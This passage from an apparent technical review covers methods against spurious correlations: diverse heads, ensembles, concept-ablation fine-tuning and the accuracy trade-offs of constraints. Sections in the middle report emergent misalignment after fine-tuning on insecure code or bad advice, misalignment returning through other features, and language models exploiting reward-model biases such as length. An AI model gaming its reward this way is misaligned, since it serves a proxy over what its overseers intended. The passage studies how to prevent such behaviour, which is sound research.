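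An image has so many pixels that models can satisfy this penalty through differences that never matter, such as responses to patterns that no real photograph contains. Teney and colleagues therefore add a second penalty, which keeps each gradient close to the directions in which natural images vary. They learn these directions from unlabelled images, ideally of the kind the model will meet in use. The choice of images matters because, in the two-signal example, if S also always equalled C in the unlabelled examples, the only natural variation would be both changing together. The second penalty would then be zero only at a = 0.5 and would push the models back towards each other.

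The models can differ in ways that are hard for people to interpret. Teney and colleagues trained three models to answer questions about pictures. When asked whether the man to the right of a hammer was wearing glasses, the models gave the same answer but relied on different parts of the picture. Accuracy on ordinary held-out data cannot identify the right model in such a set, so a team must choose by other means, such as expert knowledge or labelled examples from the setting where the model will be used.

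Lee and colleagues designed their method, DivDis, to need very few such labels. It trains one network with several last layers, called heads, each of which has to fit the training data. The heads also make predictions for unlabelled examples from the place of use, and training penalises the mutual information between each pair of heads:

MI(i, j) = Σ p(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) log [ p(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) / (p(ŷᵢ) p(ŷⱼ)) ]

Here ŷᵢ is the answer of head i, and the sum covers all combinations of answers. The full loss is

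Σᵢ (ordinary loss of head i) + λ₁ Σ MI(i, j) + λ₂ Σᵢ KL( p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y) )

The last term keeps each head's mix of predicted labels close to an expected mix p(y), so that a head cannot satisfy the penalty by labeling every new photograph a cow.

Mutual information is zero when knowing one head's answer does not help predict the other's. For two equally common classes, it reaches its maximum of 0.69 when the heads always agree or always disagree. Lee and colleagues do not simply reward disagreement, because a head that always gave the opposite of another's answer would still be using the same signal. If shape and background are unrelated in the new photographs, a shape head and a background head have a mutual information of zero.

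The program then finds the new examples on which the heads differ most, a person labels them, and the team keeps the head that gets the most right. For the cow program, one photograph of a cow on sand could be enough to choose the head.

Lee and colleagues removed every image from the Waterbirds training set whose background did not match the bird. DivDis, with two heads and 16 labels, reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4 per cent. An ordinary ensemble of two models reached 34.8 per cent, and choosing the better of two ordinary models raised this only to 36.0, so most of the gain came from making the models differ. An earlier method by Teney and others reached 33.4 per cent in Lee and colleagues' implementation. With only four labels from the deployment setting, DivDis beat both ordinary training and last-layer retraining with 128 labels.

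Results on the original datasets, which do contain exceptions, are more mixed. On CelebA, DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 55.0 per cent. An older two-stage method reached 81.1 per cent when the researchers tuned it on worst-group accuracy, but only 40.6 per cent when they used average accuracy instead. On images of tumour tissue from a hospital absent from the labelled data, DivDis had an accuracy of 90.4 per cent, compared with 86.7 per cent for the best of five other methods that used unlabelled images.

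DivDis depends on unlabelled data in which the signals often disagree. If the background matched the animal in 90 per cent of the new photographs, the shape and background heads would have a mutual information of 0.37. A background head and a head that used an unrelated cue, such as a watermark, would have a mutual information of zero. If both cues fitted the training data, that pair would therefore meet the DivDis objective better. With only two heads, there might then be no head that used shape, and the labels used to choose between them would only identify the better of two bad heads.

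### Averaging instead of choosing

A team that doesn't know which model to choose could average the outputs of several. In the two-signal example, suppose three predictors have weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on S. If S reverses, their errors are 0.41, 1.25 and 2.81, with a mean of 1.49. The predictor that averages their outputs has a weight of 0.5 and an error of 1.25, so it does better than a randomly picked predictor would on average, but worse than the best one. D'Amour and colleagues found the same limit with ImageNet networks tested on pixelated images, where an average of 50 networks never beat the best single network.

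Averaging can do much better if the predictors rely on different spurious signals. Suppose each of nine predictors gives a weight of 0.4 to C and 0.6 to its own spurious signal, and a positive output means "cow". If the spurious signals become independently random in use, each predictor follows its own signal and is wrong half the time. The average is wrong only when at least eight of the nine signals are wrong, which happens about 2 per cent of the time. If all nine predictors share one spurious signal, the average is still wrong half the time.

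Which case is more realistic is an empirical question. Teney and colleagues cite a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li that ensembles work because networks with different starting weights learn different features. But when Lee and colleagues trained models independently on a task with three equally informative inputs, each model used a roughly equal mix of all three. The ordinary ensemble's poor result on Waterbirds also suggests that its members relied on the same signal, although it had only two members.

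Reward models that are equally accurate on held-out data often score new answers differently, which makes them natural candidates for averaging. Eisenstein and colleagues combined five at a time, trying the mean score, the median, the minimum, and the mean minus the standard deviation, which lowers an answer's score when the models' scores differ. Suppose one model gives an off-topic answer a score of 2 and the other four give it −1. The mean is −0.4, the median is −1, and the mean minus the standard deviation is −1.6. If all five models wrongly give an answer 1.5, all four rules also give 1.5.

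In the experiments, language models trained or selected with an ensemble of reward models produced better answers than those that used a single reward model, as judged by a larger reward model. Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. This may explain an earlier negative result by Gleave and Irving, who suspected that their reward models were too alike because they shared one pretrained network. But even the more varied ensembles gave high scores to features that all their members favored, such as length in summaries, and the language models continued to exploit this.

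### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

A large pretrained network already represents many concepts, so a team can search its internal representations for the unwanted one. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) introduced one such method, CAFT, in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*. CAFT treats a concept as one or more directions in the network's activation space.

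The team begins by collecting candidate directions. It can use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which activations vary most, or a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, few of which are active at once. People then work out what the candidates represent and decide which to remove. If the columns of a matrix V are the chosen directions, perpendicular and of length 1, then during fine-tuning the program replaces each activation h with

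h − VVᵀh

CAFT's projection subtracts the part of the activation that lies along the unwanted directions. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) note in *Inoculation Adapters* that the projection also applies to the backward pass, which computes the weight updates. In the two-signal example, if a network has separate internal units for C and S, CAFT sets the unit for S to zero. The weight on that unit then receives no updates, so the network learns to use only C.

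The main test was whether CAFT could prevent emergent misalignment in a 32-billion-parameter coding model fine-tuned to write insecure code. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) compares CAFT's results with those of the paper's own method, GRASP. The table gives the share of misaligned answers to general questions, excluding incoherent answers, and the share of insecure code on the task itself. A higher share of insecure code means the model learned more of what the fine-tuning was meant to teach.

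| | Misaligned answers | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT with PCA | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT with a sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP | 0.0% | 92.3% |

The PCA version reduced misalignment eightfold and the sparse autoencoder version reduced it by less than half, but both lost some task performance. Before fine-tuning, the model wrote insecure code 39.9 per cent of the time, so the PCA version kept about five sixths of the increase from ordinary fine-tuning. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) points out that the researchers had tested CAFT on only two models, and that each new model needs its own sparse autoencoder and people to interpret its features.

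### Later tests and rival methods

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object that CAFT removes too much, because a pretrained model may need the same direction for legitimate parts of the task. GRASP leaves the activations alone and restricts only what fine-tuning can add. It also needs no labels for the unwanted concept. The team first fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way, using a method that adds a correction matrix to each of many weight matrices. The program finds the strongest single component of each correction, uvᵀ, and the team discards the fine-tuned model. It then fine-tunes again, and at each step the program removes that component from the gradient g:

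g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ

Here ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ measures how much of the gradient lies along uvᵀ. GRASP finds the spurious signal only if the signal is nearly the same in every example and surprising to the pretrained model, while the task is varied. If what the team wants to teach is also uniform and surprising, GRASP could block that instead. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest inspecting the component before removing it, but this requires the human judgement the method was meant to avoid.

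In a smaller model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, GRASP reduced misaligned answers from 2.7 to 0.5 per cent, and a version of CAFT that used GRASP's directions reduced them to 1.3 per cent. Each model gave 800 answers, so these rates represent about four and ten misaligned answers, too few to rank the methods with confidence. The CAFT version also followed the style of the medical training data more closely than GRASP did (2.85 out of 5, against 2.28).

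They then fine-tuned a model on right-leaning financial advice from Reddit. The probability of a right-leaning answer to unrelated political questions rose from 0.336 to 0.473 with ordinary fine-tuning, 0.459 with the CAFT version and 0.397 with GRASP. Every version of the fine-tuning also made the financial advice worse. The original model's advice scored 1.69 out of 5, compared with 0.99 with GRASP and 0.77 with ordinary fine-tuning.

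Riché and colleagues tested CAFT on data that taught a desired and an undesired trait together. In one of their nine set-ups, the training answers gave harmful recommendations about extreme sports in French, and the aim was for the model to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned. On average, CAFT offered a worse trade-off than their own method, which during training attaches a temporary component that already has the undesired trait, then removes it afterwards. The uncertainty was wide, and results varied widely between set-ups.

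A penalty on changes in behaviour elsewhere, like the one Turner and colleagues used to keep misalignment narrow, performed worst overall of the existing methods. Riché and colleagues argue that such penalties look good in tests where the goal is no generalisation at all. In their own tests, they wanted the French to carry over to other topics but not the misalignment, and a penalty on all changes cannot separate the two.

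### When the direction is wrong or incomplete

Concept removal still faces the original problem when choosing which direction to remove. Researchers usually find a direction by comparing activations on examples with and without the concept, and those examples can contain misleading cues. If most of the harmful requests in a sample use role-play and most of the harmless ones do not, the direction for "harmful" will partly represent role-play. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, treat styles of request as environments and can add an IRM penalty when searching for a direction. They found that their directions measured concepts more accurately than standard ones when the link between concept and style changed.

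They also warn against insisting on a single direction, because a model may represent the same concept differently in different contexts. Their method therefore learns a shared direction and a separate correction for each environment. Removing only the shared direction could leave part of the concept in place.

A team can check a direction by changing it and observing what the model does. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, kept only features that made a normal model misaligned when they strengthened them and made a misaligned model better when they weakened them. They then penalised fine-tuning for moving these features in the harmful direction:

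loss = (ordinary loss) + λ Σₖ max(0, zₖ − zₖ⁰)²

Here zₖ is the activation of feature k and zₖ⁰ is its activation in the original model. For features that protect against misalignment, the difference is reversed. They found the features using bad financial advice and tested the penalty on fine-tuning in six target fields. On average across the six, the penalty reduced misalignment by 93 per cent and performance on the training task by about 4 per cent.

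With prolonged fine-tuning, however, the misalignment returned. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found signs that the network had begun to produce it through other features or layers. When Gilligan-Lee and colleagues blocked a single labelled direction, misaligned answers similarly rose from 0.6 per cent after one pass through the data to 3.3 per cent after two. The proxy problem therefore also occurs inside the network, and a test early in training could miss it.

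Removing the wrong concept can also directly harm a model's predictions. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) compared two interventions on ClinicalBERT, a language model for medical text. Blocking features that represented artefacts of the records improved its predictions, while blocking the same number of features related to mortality made them worse.

These methods often need less foresight than methods that require naming the signal at the start, but most still need someone to have seen the failure. Ustaomeroglu and Qu began with a model that was already misaligned, and GRASP begins with an ordinary fine-tuning run. A team that had never heard of emergent misalignment would have had to notice it, or recognise it among the candidate directions, before removing it.

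### What the methods would need in the hospital case

A team that did not know that the kidney-injury model relied on the timing and choice of tests could use IRM, treating each hospital as an environment. But if doctors everywhere order extra tests at night for patients who worry them, the link between those orders and kidney injury is stable across hospitals, and IRM would not exclude it. The team would need data from hospitals with different routines for ordering tests.

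DivDis could use unlabelled records from such a hospital to train one head to use test results and another to use order patterns. To choose between the heads, the team would need the outcomes of a few patients on whom they disagreed, or a doctor who could tell what each head was using. Averaging would need no new data, but all 15 networks that D'Amour and colleagues trained relied on hospital routines to some degree, so their average probably would too.

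A team using concept removal could easily find a direction for the hour, but removing it would still leave the network able to represent a doctor's decision to order a few specific tests.

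## Whether a constraint costs iid performance

Some constraints, such as deleting the timestamp from the kidney model, barely lower performance on the ordinary test, but worst-group training on CelebA lowered average accuracy by nearly three points. D'Amour and colleagues expect little loss wherever underspecification is the main problem. As evidence, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* cites its own kidney result, one study of gender in language models, and one of robustness in image models.

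### What the argument assumes

Let G be the set of predictors in F that satisfy a constraint, and suppose that one of them, g, is in the near-optimal set. The best predictor in G, written f_G, is at least as good as g, so

R(f_G) ≤ R(g) ≤ R(f*) + ε

The best constrained predictor therefore loses at most the tolerance. But a team never has f_G or f* in hand. Constrained training gives it some predictor f̂_G, ordinary training gives it some f̂, and the cost it measures is

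R(f̂_G) − R(f̂) = [R(f_G) − R(f*)] + [R(f̂_G) − R(f_G)] − [R(f̂) − R(f*)]

The first bracket is the amount by which the constraint itself reduces the best achievable iid performance, and it is never negative. The other two measure how far training falls short of the best available predictor, with and without the constraint.

For a constraint to reduce measured iid performance only slightly, three things should hold. The model class must contain an accurate predictor that makes little use of the unwanted signal. The constraint must not exclude that predictor, as it might if it also blocks useful information. And training must find that predictor, or one about as good, from a limited amount of data.

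A constraint can also improve iid performance, because ordinary training does not always reach the best achievable score. The linear model of Puli and colleagues relied on a shortcut and scored about 84 per cent on iid data, where 100 per cent was achievable. A constraint that led it to use the core signal would have raised that score.

### Whether an accurate predictor without the signal exists

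Under structural conflict there is no such predictor, and the iid accuracy lost by ignoring the spurious signal depends on how much that signal improves prediction. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates classification from shape and colour. Colour matches the label with probability p in training and 1 − p in the test. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.98, an ordinary model's accuracy rises towards 99 per cent on the training data and falls to 14 per cent on the test data. A predictor that uses only shape stays near 85 per cent on both. Ignoring colour therefore does not reduce iid accuracy at p = 0.5, but reduces it by about 14 points at p = 0.98.

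How much a constraint lowers iid performance also depends on the metric. Suppose shape and colour are both yes-or-no cues that make errors independently, with shape right 85 per cent of the time and colour 80 per cent. When they disagree, the best guess is to follow shape, so colour does not raise accuracy. Colour does improve the probability estimates, because the label that shape indicates is correct 96 per cent of the time when colour agrees and 59 per cent when it doesn't. Dropping colour would therefore leave accuracy unchanged but worsen the estimates of risk that a hospital needs.

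A rising score on biased data is weaker evidence of a conflict than it looks. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) raised the association between trucks and the colour white from 0.75 to 0.9. Accuracy on trucks in the biased data rose by 4.2 per cent, while the detection score for trucks on an unbiased test set fell by 21 per cent. But the stronger association makes the biased task easier, and the experiment did not measure how well a detector that ignored colour would have done on that task.

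*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) comes closer to measuring a loss of iid performance. It fine-tuned two vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on sets with a growing share of examples that contain misleading cues. Both models improved on examples with kinds of misleading cue absent from the fine-tuning, but got worse on ordinary images. The paper suggests that the models had been using shortcuts to do well on the ordinary images. Another possible cause is that ordinary images made up a shrinking share of the fine-tuning set, which could lower accuracy on them even if the task required no shortcut.

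Variation between seeds cannot establish whether a model can predict accurately without a spurious signal. A single accurate network with low reliance on that signal can, but the result may not extend to removing several signals at once. Suppose a tag on each photograph always agrees with the colour, and either one predicts the label much better than shape does. Deleting either the tag or the colour leaves iid accuracy unchanged, but deleting both lowers it substantially. A team that has shown that two constraints each preserve accuracy therefore still has to test them together.

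### Constraints that remove too much

A badly chosen constraint can exclude an accurate predictor even if that predictor ignores the signal. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) cites Zhao and Gordon's proof that if the label is more common in one group than in another, no representation uncorrelated with group membership can support the best classifier.

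For the cow program, suppose cows and camels are equally common and the background matches the animal in 95 per cent of photographs. A predictor that uses only shape could be right every time. If the program's answers must be uncorrelated with the background, it has to answer "cow" for the same share q of photographs on grass and on sand. It is then wrong on at least 0.95 − q of the grass photographs, where 95 per cent of the animals are cows, and on at least q − 0.05 of the sand photographs, where 5 per cent are cows. The average error is therefore at least 45 per cent for any q.

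The shape predictor fails this requirement even though it never uses the background. The conditional penalty of Veitch and colleagues would have allowed that predictor without reducing iid performance.

*Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (Webster, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares two constraints meant to weaken the link between gender and occupation in BERT, one targeted and one blunt. D'Amour and colleagues cite this language-model study in their underspecification paper, but Webster, Wang and their coauthor Beutel worked on both papers, so it is not fully independent support. The targeted constraint, counterfactual data augmentation, adds a copy of each sentence that contains a gendered word, with the gender swapped (for example, "man" becomes "woman"), and pretrains the model on both versions. The blunt constraint increases dropout, which switches off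 random parts of the network during training, and needs no information about gender.

The table gives their results for the large version of BERT. The first two measures are the correlations described in the section on identically trained models. The third comes from a task in which the model identifies people's professions from web biographies. It is the slope relating the accuracy gap between women and men to the share of women in each profession.

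| | Original | More dropout | Gender-swapped text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender correlation, pronouns | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Gender correlation, sentence similarity | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| Gender slope, biographies | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Task score, pronouns | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Task score, sentence similarity | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Task score, biographies | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Training on the swapped text nearly eliminated the gender correlation for sentence similarity without lowering the task score. For pronouns, it reduced the correlation by a third and lowered the score by 0.01. In another model, ALBERT, the correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.20 for sentence similarity and from 0.50 to 0.12 for pronouns, and each task score fell by 0.01. This is good evidence that most of the gender correlation was unnecessary for those two tasks.

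The biography test is the only one of the three gender tests that uses real text instead of filled-in templates. On this test, the swapped text neither lowered the task score nor reduced the slope. Webster and colleagues warn that the biographies contain labelling errors, so the slope may be unreliable. Still, the result does not support the claim that a constraint can reduce reliance without lowering accuracy, because measured reliance did not fall.

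Dropout reduced performance more. It lowered the pronoun score by 0.05, and it also lowered the similarity score, though those results varied widely across five runs (a standard deviation of 0.15). When the researchers froze most of the network's layers before fine-tuning, the dropout model lost further accuracy while the model trained on swapped text did not, which suggests that dropout had removed some useful features. *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models* (2023) also raises the concern that dropout may prevent a model from learning desirable associations along with undesirable ones. The effect depends on the amount of dropout and the model. In ALBERT, a small amount reduced both correlations and lowered the score on any task by at most 0.01.

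*The Impact of Debiasing* also argues that researchers underestimate how much such methods reduce performance. A loss is easy to miss in an average over a whole benchmark. If 5 per cent of the test examples involve gender and accuracy on those falls by 10 points, the overall score falls by half a point.

### Removing a feature that adds nothing

Khani and Liang show that removing a spurious feature can raise the error even when an accurate predictor without the feature exists and the removal leaves every core feature intact. In their simplest example, the label is

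y = 2z₁ + 2z₂

where z₁ and z₂ are core features. The spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂. It adds no information, because anyone who knows z₁ and z₂ can compute it. The training set has one example, with z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so that s = 1 and y = 2.

Many sets of weights fit this example. Khani and Liang assume that training picks the one with the smallest sum of squares, as gradient descent does in a linear model when it starts from zero. Without s, the model gives z₁ a weight of 2 and z₂ a weight of 0, for a sum of 4. With s, it can split the work. It gives z₁ and s a weight of 1 each, for a sum of only 2, and its prediction is

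z₁ + s = 2z₁ + αz₂

The model's weight on z₂ is therefore α, although the training data contained no information about z₂. Whether this helps depends on how close α is to the true weight of 2. The table gives the squared error on new data when z₂ has mean zero and variance 1.

| α | Prediction with s | Error with s | Error without s |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2z₁ − z₂ | 9 | 4 |
| 0 | 2z₁ | 4 | 4 |
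| 1 | 2z₁ + z₂ | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2z₁ + 2z₂ | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 2z₁ + 4z₂ | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 2z₁ + 5z₂ | 9 | 4 |

Removing s raises the error whenever α is between 0 and 4, even though the weights (2, 2) give perfect predictions without s. The entire increase comes from training, because there is too little data to find those weights and training gets closer to them with s than without it.

The general condition for linear models has two parts. First, s and the label must be related with the same sign in the directions the training data do not cover as in those they do, with more weight given to directions in which the test data vary more. Second, the weight training gives to s must be less than twice the weight that would work best in the uncovered directions. In the example, the weight on s is 1 and the best weight would be 2/α, which gives the limits of 0 and 4 on α.

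A team cannot check this condition from the spurious feature and the label alone. Khani and Liang prove that for almost any list of labels and spurious values, there are core features for which removing the spurious feature helps and others for which it hurts. This holds even if the team has balanced its data so that the spurious feature and the label are unrelated.

These results concern error when s keeps its usual relation to the core features. Khani and Liang prove that if s can change on its own, a model that uses s always has higher error under the worst such change than the model without s.

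### Who gains and who loses

Removing s can help one group and hurt another. Suppose there is a third core feature with a true weight of 2, the spurious feature s is z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, and the single training example again has only z₁ different from zero. The model with s then predicts 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, which has the correct weight on z₂ but the wrong sign on z₃. Removing s raises the error from 0 to 4 in a group where only z₂ varies, and lowers it from 16 to 4 in a group where only z₃ varies.

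Khani and Liang found similar effects in real data with small training sets, averaging over 50 runs. In one task, the network saw two handwritten digits side by side and had to name the one on the left. The digit on the right matched it 90 per cent of the time, and the spurious feature was an extra input giving the right-hand digit's label. In another, the network decided from a photograph whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick, with an extra input for whether the celebrity was wearing earrings. In the third, a model judged whether comments were toxic, with or without identity terms such as "gay" or "black". The last column of the table gives results for a repair described below.

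| | Share of test data | Accuracy with the feature | Without it | Without it, after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two digits** | 100% | 92.7 | 92.1 | 92.7 |
| Same digit | 90% | 96.6 | 94.8 | 96.2 |
| Different digits | 10% | 53.4 | 64.1 | 56.7 |
| **Lipstick** | 100% | 83.5 | 82.5 | 83.2 |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52% | 85.4 | 82.0 | 83.4 |
| Earrings only | 3% | 33.3 | 59.1 | 58.7 |
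| Lipstick only | 29% | 79.6 | 85.2 | 84.8 |
| Both | 16% | 95.0 | 84.1 | 85.2 |
| **Toxic comments** | 100% | 90.1 | 89.0 | 89.6 |

Removing the feature lowered average accuracy by about one point or less, but the changes within groups were much larger. Accuracy rose by 26 points for people who wore earrings without lipstick and fell by 11 for people who wore both. For comments that contained "gay", accuracy fell by 40 points on toxic ones and rose by 19 on harmless ones.

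The loss in the digit task shrank as Khani and Liang added training data, as one would expect if a shortage of examples caused it. Part of the loss on comments came from a structural conflict, because the identity terms helped to predict the labels. Some comments would be toxic about one group but not about another, and the labellers had also marked phrases such as "username is gay" as toxic, so part of what the terms predicted was the labellers' prejudice.

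Removing one spurious feature can increase reliance on another. Khani and Liang removed hair colour from the inputs of a model that predicted whether people wore lipstick, but kept earrings as an input. Accuracy for people who wore only earrings fell from 37.0 to 33.3 per cent.

### A repair that uses unlabelled data

If the cost comes from a shortage of labelled examples, unlabelled ones may reduce it. Khani and Liang use a method called robust self-training. They first train a model with the spurious feature on the labelled data and use it to label many unlabelled examples. They then train a second model without the feature on both sets.

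In the example with two core features, z₂ varies in the unlabelled data. The first model labels each unlabelled example as 2z₁ + αz₂, and the second model learns those weights directly, without using s. Khani and Liang prove that in the linear case, with enough unlabelled examples, the second model makes exactly the same predictions as the first, so removing s does not reduce performance.

But the second model also reproduces the first one's mistakes. If α is −1, self-training preserves an error of 9, whereas deleting s alone would have reduced it to 4. The method also lets the second model reconstruct the missing feature from other inputs. In the digit task, the right-hand digit was still in the network's input. Self-training restored average accuracy to 92.7 per cent, but accuracy on pairs of different digits fell from 64.1 to 56.7 per cent, about two thirds of the way back to its level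 before the removal. Much of the recovery seems to have come from renewed reliance on the right-hand digit.

Self-training worked better on the lipstick task, where it recovered 0.7 of the 1.0 points lost and preserved almost all of the gain for people who wore only earrings. For toxic comments, it recovered about half of the loss.

### Robustness and accuracy in image models

The second outside study that D'Amour and colleagues cite, *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020), also covers robust self-training. It examines changes to a photograph that are too small for a person to notice but can change a network's answer. Adversarial training defends against them by adding altered photographs with their correct labels to the training data, but it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs.

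Raghunathan and colleagues argue that a classifier can be both accurate and robust, contrary to what some researchers had concluded. They note that people are both, and that large networks are flexible enough to represent such a classifier. They attribute the tradeoff to limited data, and show with a small linear example that even adding correct data can hurt performance.

Suppose the true weights on two features are 1 and 0, and the model gives both a weight of zero because the training data contain no information about either. A new example has both features equal to 1 and a label of 1. The smallest weights that fit it are ½ and ½, which is closer to the truth for the first feature and further from it for the second. If the features have variances of 1 and 9, the error rises from 1 to 2.5. This cannot happen once the training data cover every direction.

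Raghunathan and colleagues prove that robust self-training eliminates the conflict in linear regression without noise. They then test it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 500,000 extra unlabelled images. Robust accuracy in the table is accuracy after an attack that can change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training.

| | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
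|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial training with self-training | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES with self-training | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Self-training recovered about half of the lost accuracy and also improved robustness, but the best robust model was still 3.4 points less accurate than the ordinary one. The fairer comparison is with ordinary self-training on the same unlabelled images, which reached 96.4 per cent, 4.6 points above the best robust model. The accuracy lost to adversarial training shrank as the labelled dataset grew, which supports the explanation that limited data causes the loss but doesn't show that the loss would reach zero.

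Rotating and shifting the photographs gave a clearer case of a constraint that did not lower iid performance. Training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts raised accuracy under such changes from 0.2 to 73.9 per cent, and ordinary accuracy rose slightly, from 94.6 to 95.0. With self-training, the figures were 75.1 and 95.8. D'Amour and colleagues cite the study only for the claim that robustness and ordinary accuracy need not fundamentally conflict, which these results support. A team with a fixed amount of data may still have to accept lower ordinary accuracy to gain robustness.

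### Whether iid and shifted accuracy rise together

Broader studies compare many models' iid accuracy with their accuracy on data from a different distribution (shifted accuracy). If the two always rose together, any constraint that lowered iid accuracy would probably also make the model perform worse in use, and the best way to improve a model would be to improve its iid accuracy.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, ranging from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its iid accuracy, rescaling both to stretch out differences near 0 and 100 per cent. On several image datasets the points fell almost exactly on a rising line. The line explained 99.7 per cent of the variation for 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a newly collected version of it, and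 98.4 per cent for models tested on satellite photographs from later years than their training data. Changing a model's settings, the length of training or the amount of data moved the model along the line but not off it.

When models fall close to the line, those with equal iid accuracy also have nearly equal shifted accuracy, so a constraint can do little to raise shifted accuracy without raising iid accuracy too. But the line did not appear on every dataset. On Camelyon17, where the task is to find tumours in tissue images from an unfamiliar hospital, models with 95 per cent iid accuracy had shifted accuracies ranging from about 50 per cent, which is chance, to 95 per cent.

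Miller and colleagues prove that a line appears in a simple model of the data if the shift moves the data in a random direction that is independent of the trained models. The relation can fail to hold if an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction. When a spurious signal fails, the data change in a direction that training has taught many of the models to use, so the shift is not random, even though no adversary chose it.

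Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked for the opposite pattern, in which models with better iid accuracy do worse on shifted data. They took ten networks that other researchers had trained on Camelyon17 with different seeds and retrained only the last layer of each, for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, longer training slightly raised iid accuracy and lowered shifted accuracy. The pattern became obvious when they added models trained to differ from one another, using a penalty on similar gradients like the one described in the previous section. Inverse relations also appeared on four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds.

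An inverse relation between iid and shifted accuracy in a set of models describes only those models, and does not prove that better behaviour in use must lower iid accuracy. Teney and colleagues point out that other methods, which build in knowledge of the Camelyon17 task, exceed both the best iid accuracy and the best shifted accuracy in their experiment. The models they trained showed a trade-off, but a better constraint could improve both scores.

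### Why selecting by iid score hides the trade-off

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies did not report inverse relations partly because of how researchers chose their models. When the team kept only the models trained in the ordinary way for ten passes and put all ten networks in one plot, the falling pattern disappeared. The remaining models formed a vertical line, with similar iid accuracy but very different accuracy on shifted data, which is the usual sign of underspecification.

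The earlier fog example shows how selection can hide a trade-off. The predictor that used only shape had an iid error of 2.5 per cent, against 1 per cent for the one that always used the background. A researcher who keeps only models with an iid error of about 1 per cent discards every shape-only predictor before testing on new backgrounds, and so finds no trade-off among the remaining models.

Researchers commonly select models by their accuracy on the training distribution because they need some rule for choosing. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a method for handling new distributions is incomplete without such a rule. It compared nine methods on seven datasets under the same conditions and found that careful ordinary training did as well as the specialised methods. Teney and colleagues object to a later comparison that selected models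 by their accuracy on the training distribution, because it could not have shown a benefit that required giving up some of this iid accuracy.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that on many popular benchmarks, accuracy on shifted data rises with iid accuracy because the shifted data do not include harmful changes in the spurious signals. Good results from ordinary training on these benchmarks are therefore little evidence that it is robust. On this view, the correlation may show that a benchmark is unsuitable for studying shortcuts, rather than that shortcuts are harmless.

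*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a search method called OODSelect and found harmful shifts hidden inside tests whose overall results looked good. According to MIT IMES's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Salaudeen trained thousands of models on data from one setting, then looked for examples from a second setting that the models with the best iid accuracy got wrong. The researchers separated these from examples that were just hard to classify. On widely used benchmarks, they found subsets where the usual positive relation between accuracy in the two settings did not hold, although it held for the test set as a whole.

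A search through many examples will find some that the best models get wrong by chance. But the result is more convincing because the examples in a subset had something recognisable in common. It also fits the lipstick task, where the average changed by one point even though it included changes of 26 and 11 points in opposite directions.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that label noise combined with many irrelevant features can also be enough to make iid and shifted accuracy negatively correlated. It proves a lower bound on the shifted error of a linear classifier under such conditions. This resembles the memorisation of exceptions that Puli and colleagues describe.

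Comparing models of very different quality is a poor way to test whether a constraint lowers iid performance, because better models tend to do better on everything. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) addresses this problem in language models by using regression to remove the effect of iid performance before correlating scores on different shifted tests. The most direct test is to compare models trained with and without the constraint in an otherwise identical pipeline.

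### How a team can test whether a constraint is free

Before training, the team should decide how much iid performance it is willing to lose. It should also set aside a stress test for reliance on the unwanted signal, and not use that test to choose settings. It then trains several models with the constraint and several without, using the same data and putting equal effort into tuning. If reliance clearly falls and the iid loss stays within the tolerance, the loss is negligible for practical purposes. If reliance does not fall, as with Webster and colleagues' biographies, the iid score doesn't matter.

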